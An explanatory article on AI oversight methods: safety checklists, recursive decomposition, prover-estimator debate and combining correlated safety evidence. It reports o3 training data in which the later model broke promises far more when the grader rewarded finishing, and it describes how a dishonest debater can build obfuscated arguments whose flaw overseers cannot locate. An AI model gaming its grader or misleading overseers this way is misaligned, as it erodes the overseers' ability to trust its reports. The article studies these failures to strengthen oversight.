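| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. The trend was also upward on average across 14 coding tests, though stronger on some than others. These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader and less responsive to its developers, although the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released and the training run wasn't specifically about checklists.

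Suppose one question on a safety checklist is whether an agent keeps its promises. The late version of the agent would usually pass if it expected the grader to reward honesty. A reviewer could answer the question correctly and still learn little about what the agent would do if it expected a different reward, or none.

### Splitting a question until each part is easy

Nobody can write a complete list of questions in advance for very complicated work. Recursive decomposition lets AI systems produce the sub-questions as they go. One system splits a claim into smaller claims, an opponent chooses one to dispute, and they split that one again, until the remaining question is easy for a person to judge.

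*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a shared library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

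If each round halves the argument, 20 rounds can reduce a million steps to one. Writing out every step for a person to check may be impossible because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system's short calculation can become extremely long when written in a form that people can judge. But the method works only if the opponent knows which part to dispute.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

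Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this condition often failed when people debated physics problems. The dishonest debater could build an argument in which every step looked plausible, even though at least one was wrong and neither side could tell which. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this by claiming that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and the honest one still won't know which part to dispute.

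A debater can do something similar with ordinary questions. He chooses a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his answer, then does the same with another claim. If his answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000, so his argument almost certainly relies on at least one false claim. He doesn't have to know which one.

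Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. An overseer who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. An overseer who marks all 100 as sound answers 99% of the sub-questions correctly but gets the conclusion wrong. This is a severe problem for any method that judges overseers by how well they answer each sub-question.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so rejecting every long argument isn't a good solution. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out already had about 30 steps each. Where the two sides disagreed most, one was almost 100% sure of a step and the other was 96% sure. To reach the right verdict, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a step, which is hard for a non-expert.

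### Rejecting fragile arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the opponent has to do. In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits the claim into parts, and the estimator estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with the chosen part, and a person judges the last part. The prover gains points for correctly identifying the estimator's errors.

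The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. If one of 100 parts is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points, so the prover gains almost nothing.

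An honest prover can also lose this way, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every part. To prevent this, the prover needs an argument that survives small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance of error in any part

Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. If each finding has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are related. If a claim requires 50 findings to all be right, ρ is 50 and the limit is 50%.

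The theory guarantees that an honest prover wins if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every sub-question in it. It also guarantees that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the prover's argument is unstable, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The theory also assumes that the person who judges the last part of the argument gets it right.

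With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees more than 95% accuracy only if no more than about one question in 25,600 lacks a stable, answerable argument. Training might work well under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The estimator's computing limit also grows more than eightfold with each part added to a split, so the prover can't divide a claim into very many parts at once.

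Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler procedure with a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question, not just on average. The opponent either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses, or uses calculated probabilities to pick a part to check. If the prover falsely claims that two-thirds of papers support a conclusion, checking one of the supposedly supporting papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one that doesn't, and eleven checks have about a 96% chance. If the prover claims that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single miscounted paper could be decisive, and the only sure way to find it is to check all 50.

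With three levels of splitting and ρ = 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 190 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgment.

These advances help protect overseers from false arguments, but they reject fragile true arguments along with fragile false ones. That is sensible when deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but it could lead overseers to miss an important conclusion if the only good evidence for it is a long chain of reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the encouraging result in its title, but also warns that AI judges may find persuasive wrong arguments much harder to recognise on questions without an objective answer.

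### Parts that share an assumption

Safety assessments contain many such questions. An overseer can split an assessment into experiments and each experiment into steps, but someone still has to judge how relevant an experiment on one model is to the next model, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in this kind of research.

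Combining the parts is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI agent has no hidden objective. If each result were twice as likely when the agent has no hidden objective as when it has one, ten independent results would reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 50% to about 0.1%. But the papers all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, so their results are not independent.

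Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in that case a dangerous agent would produce the same results as a safe one. The probability of a hidden objective is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still approve an agent that is far too risky.

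A question about shared assumptions would help if the question writer knew which assumptions to ask about. Some links are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others may come from the AI researchers' shared training or from biases their human reviewers share. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can express the possibility that several claims will fail together, but even ten claims have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't combine related, uncertain findings well enough for safety assessments.

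### What an expert's list gives a non-expert

An expert who writes a list of questions passes on knowledge of what to look for. If the list for the solar energy report includes "Does the report give a figure for how much power the cells lose each year?", a lay reader can answer it by checking the report.

The list helps much less in deciding whether that figure is right, or whether a laboratory test predicts how the cells will perform on a roof. The expert can add more questions, but only up to a point. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they can support, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts and instincts developed over many cases. Replacing these with simple steps can make an argument so long that a flaw could go unnoticed.

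Even a good list of questions becomes less informative once a developer trains a model on it. Suppose half of all reports have a serious flaw, and a list passes 90% of sound reports and 30% of flawed ones. A report that passes is then 75% likely to be sound. If training raises the pass rates to 99% for sound reports and 95% for flawed ones, a report that passes is only 51% likely to be sound, even if the reader answers every question correctly.

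Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some expert criteria out of training, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with doctors' criteria. They should also avoid repeatedly using the same list of criteria to choose between versions of a model, since that selects for versions that happen to satisfy the list. Experts should review some of the work without the list, because they may notice problems that the list's author never thought to ask about.
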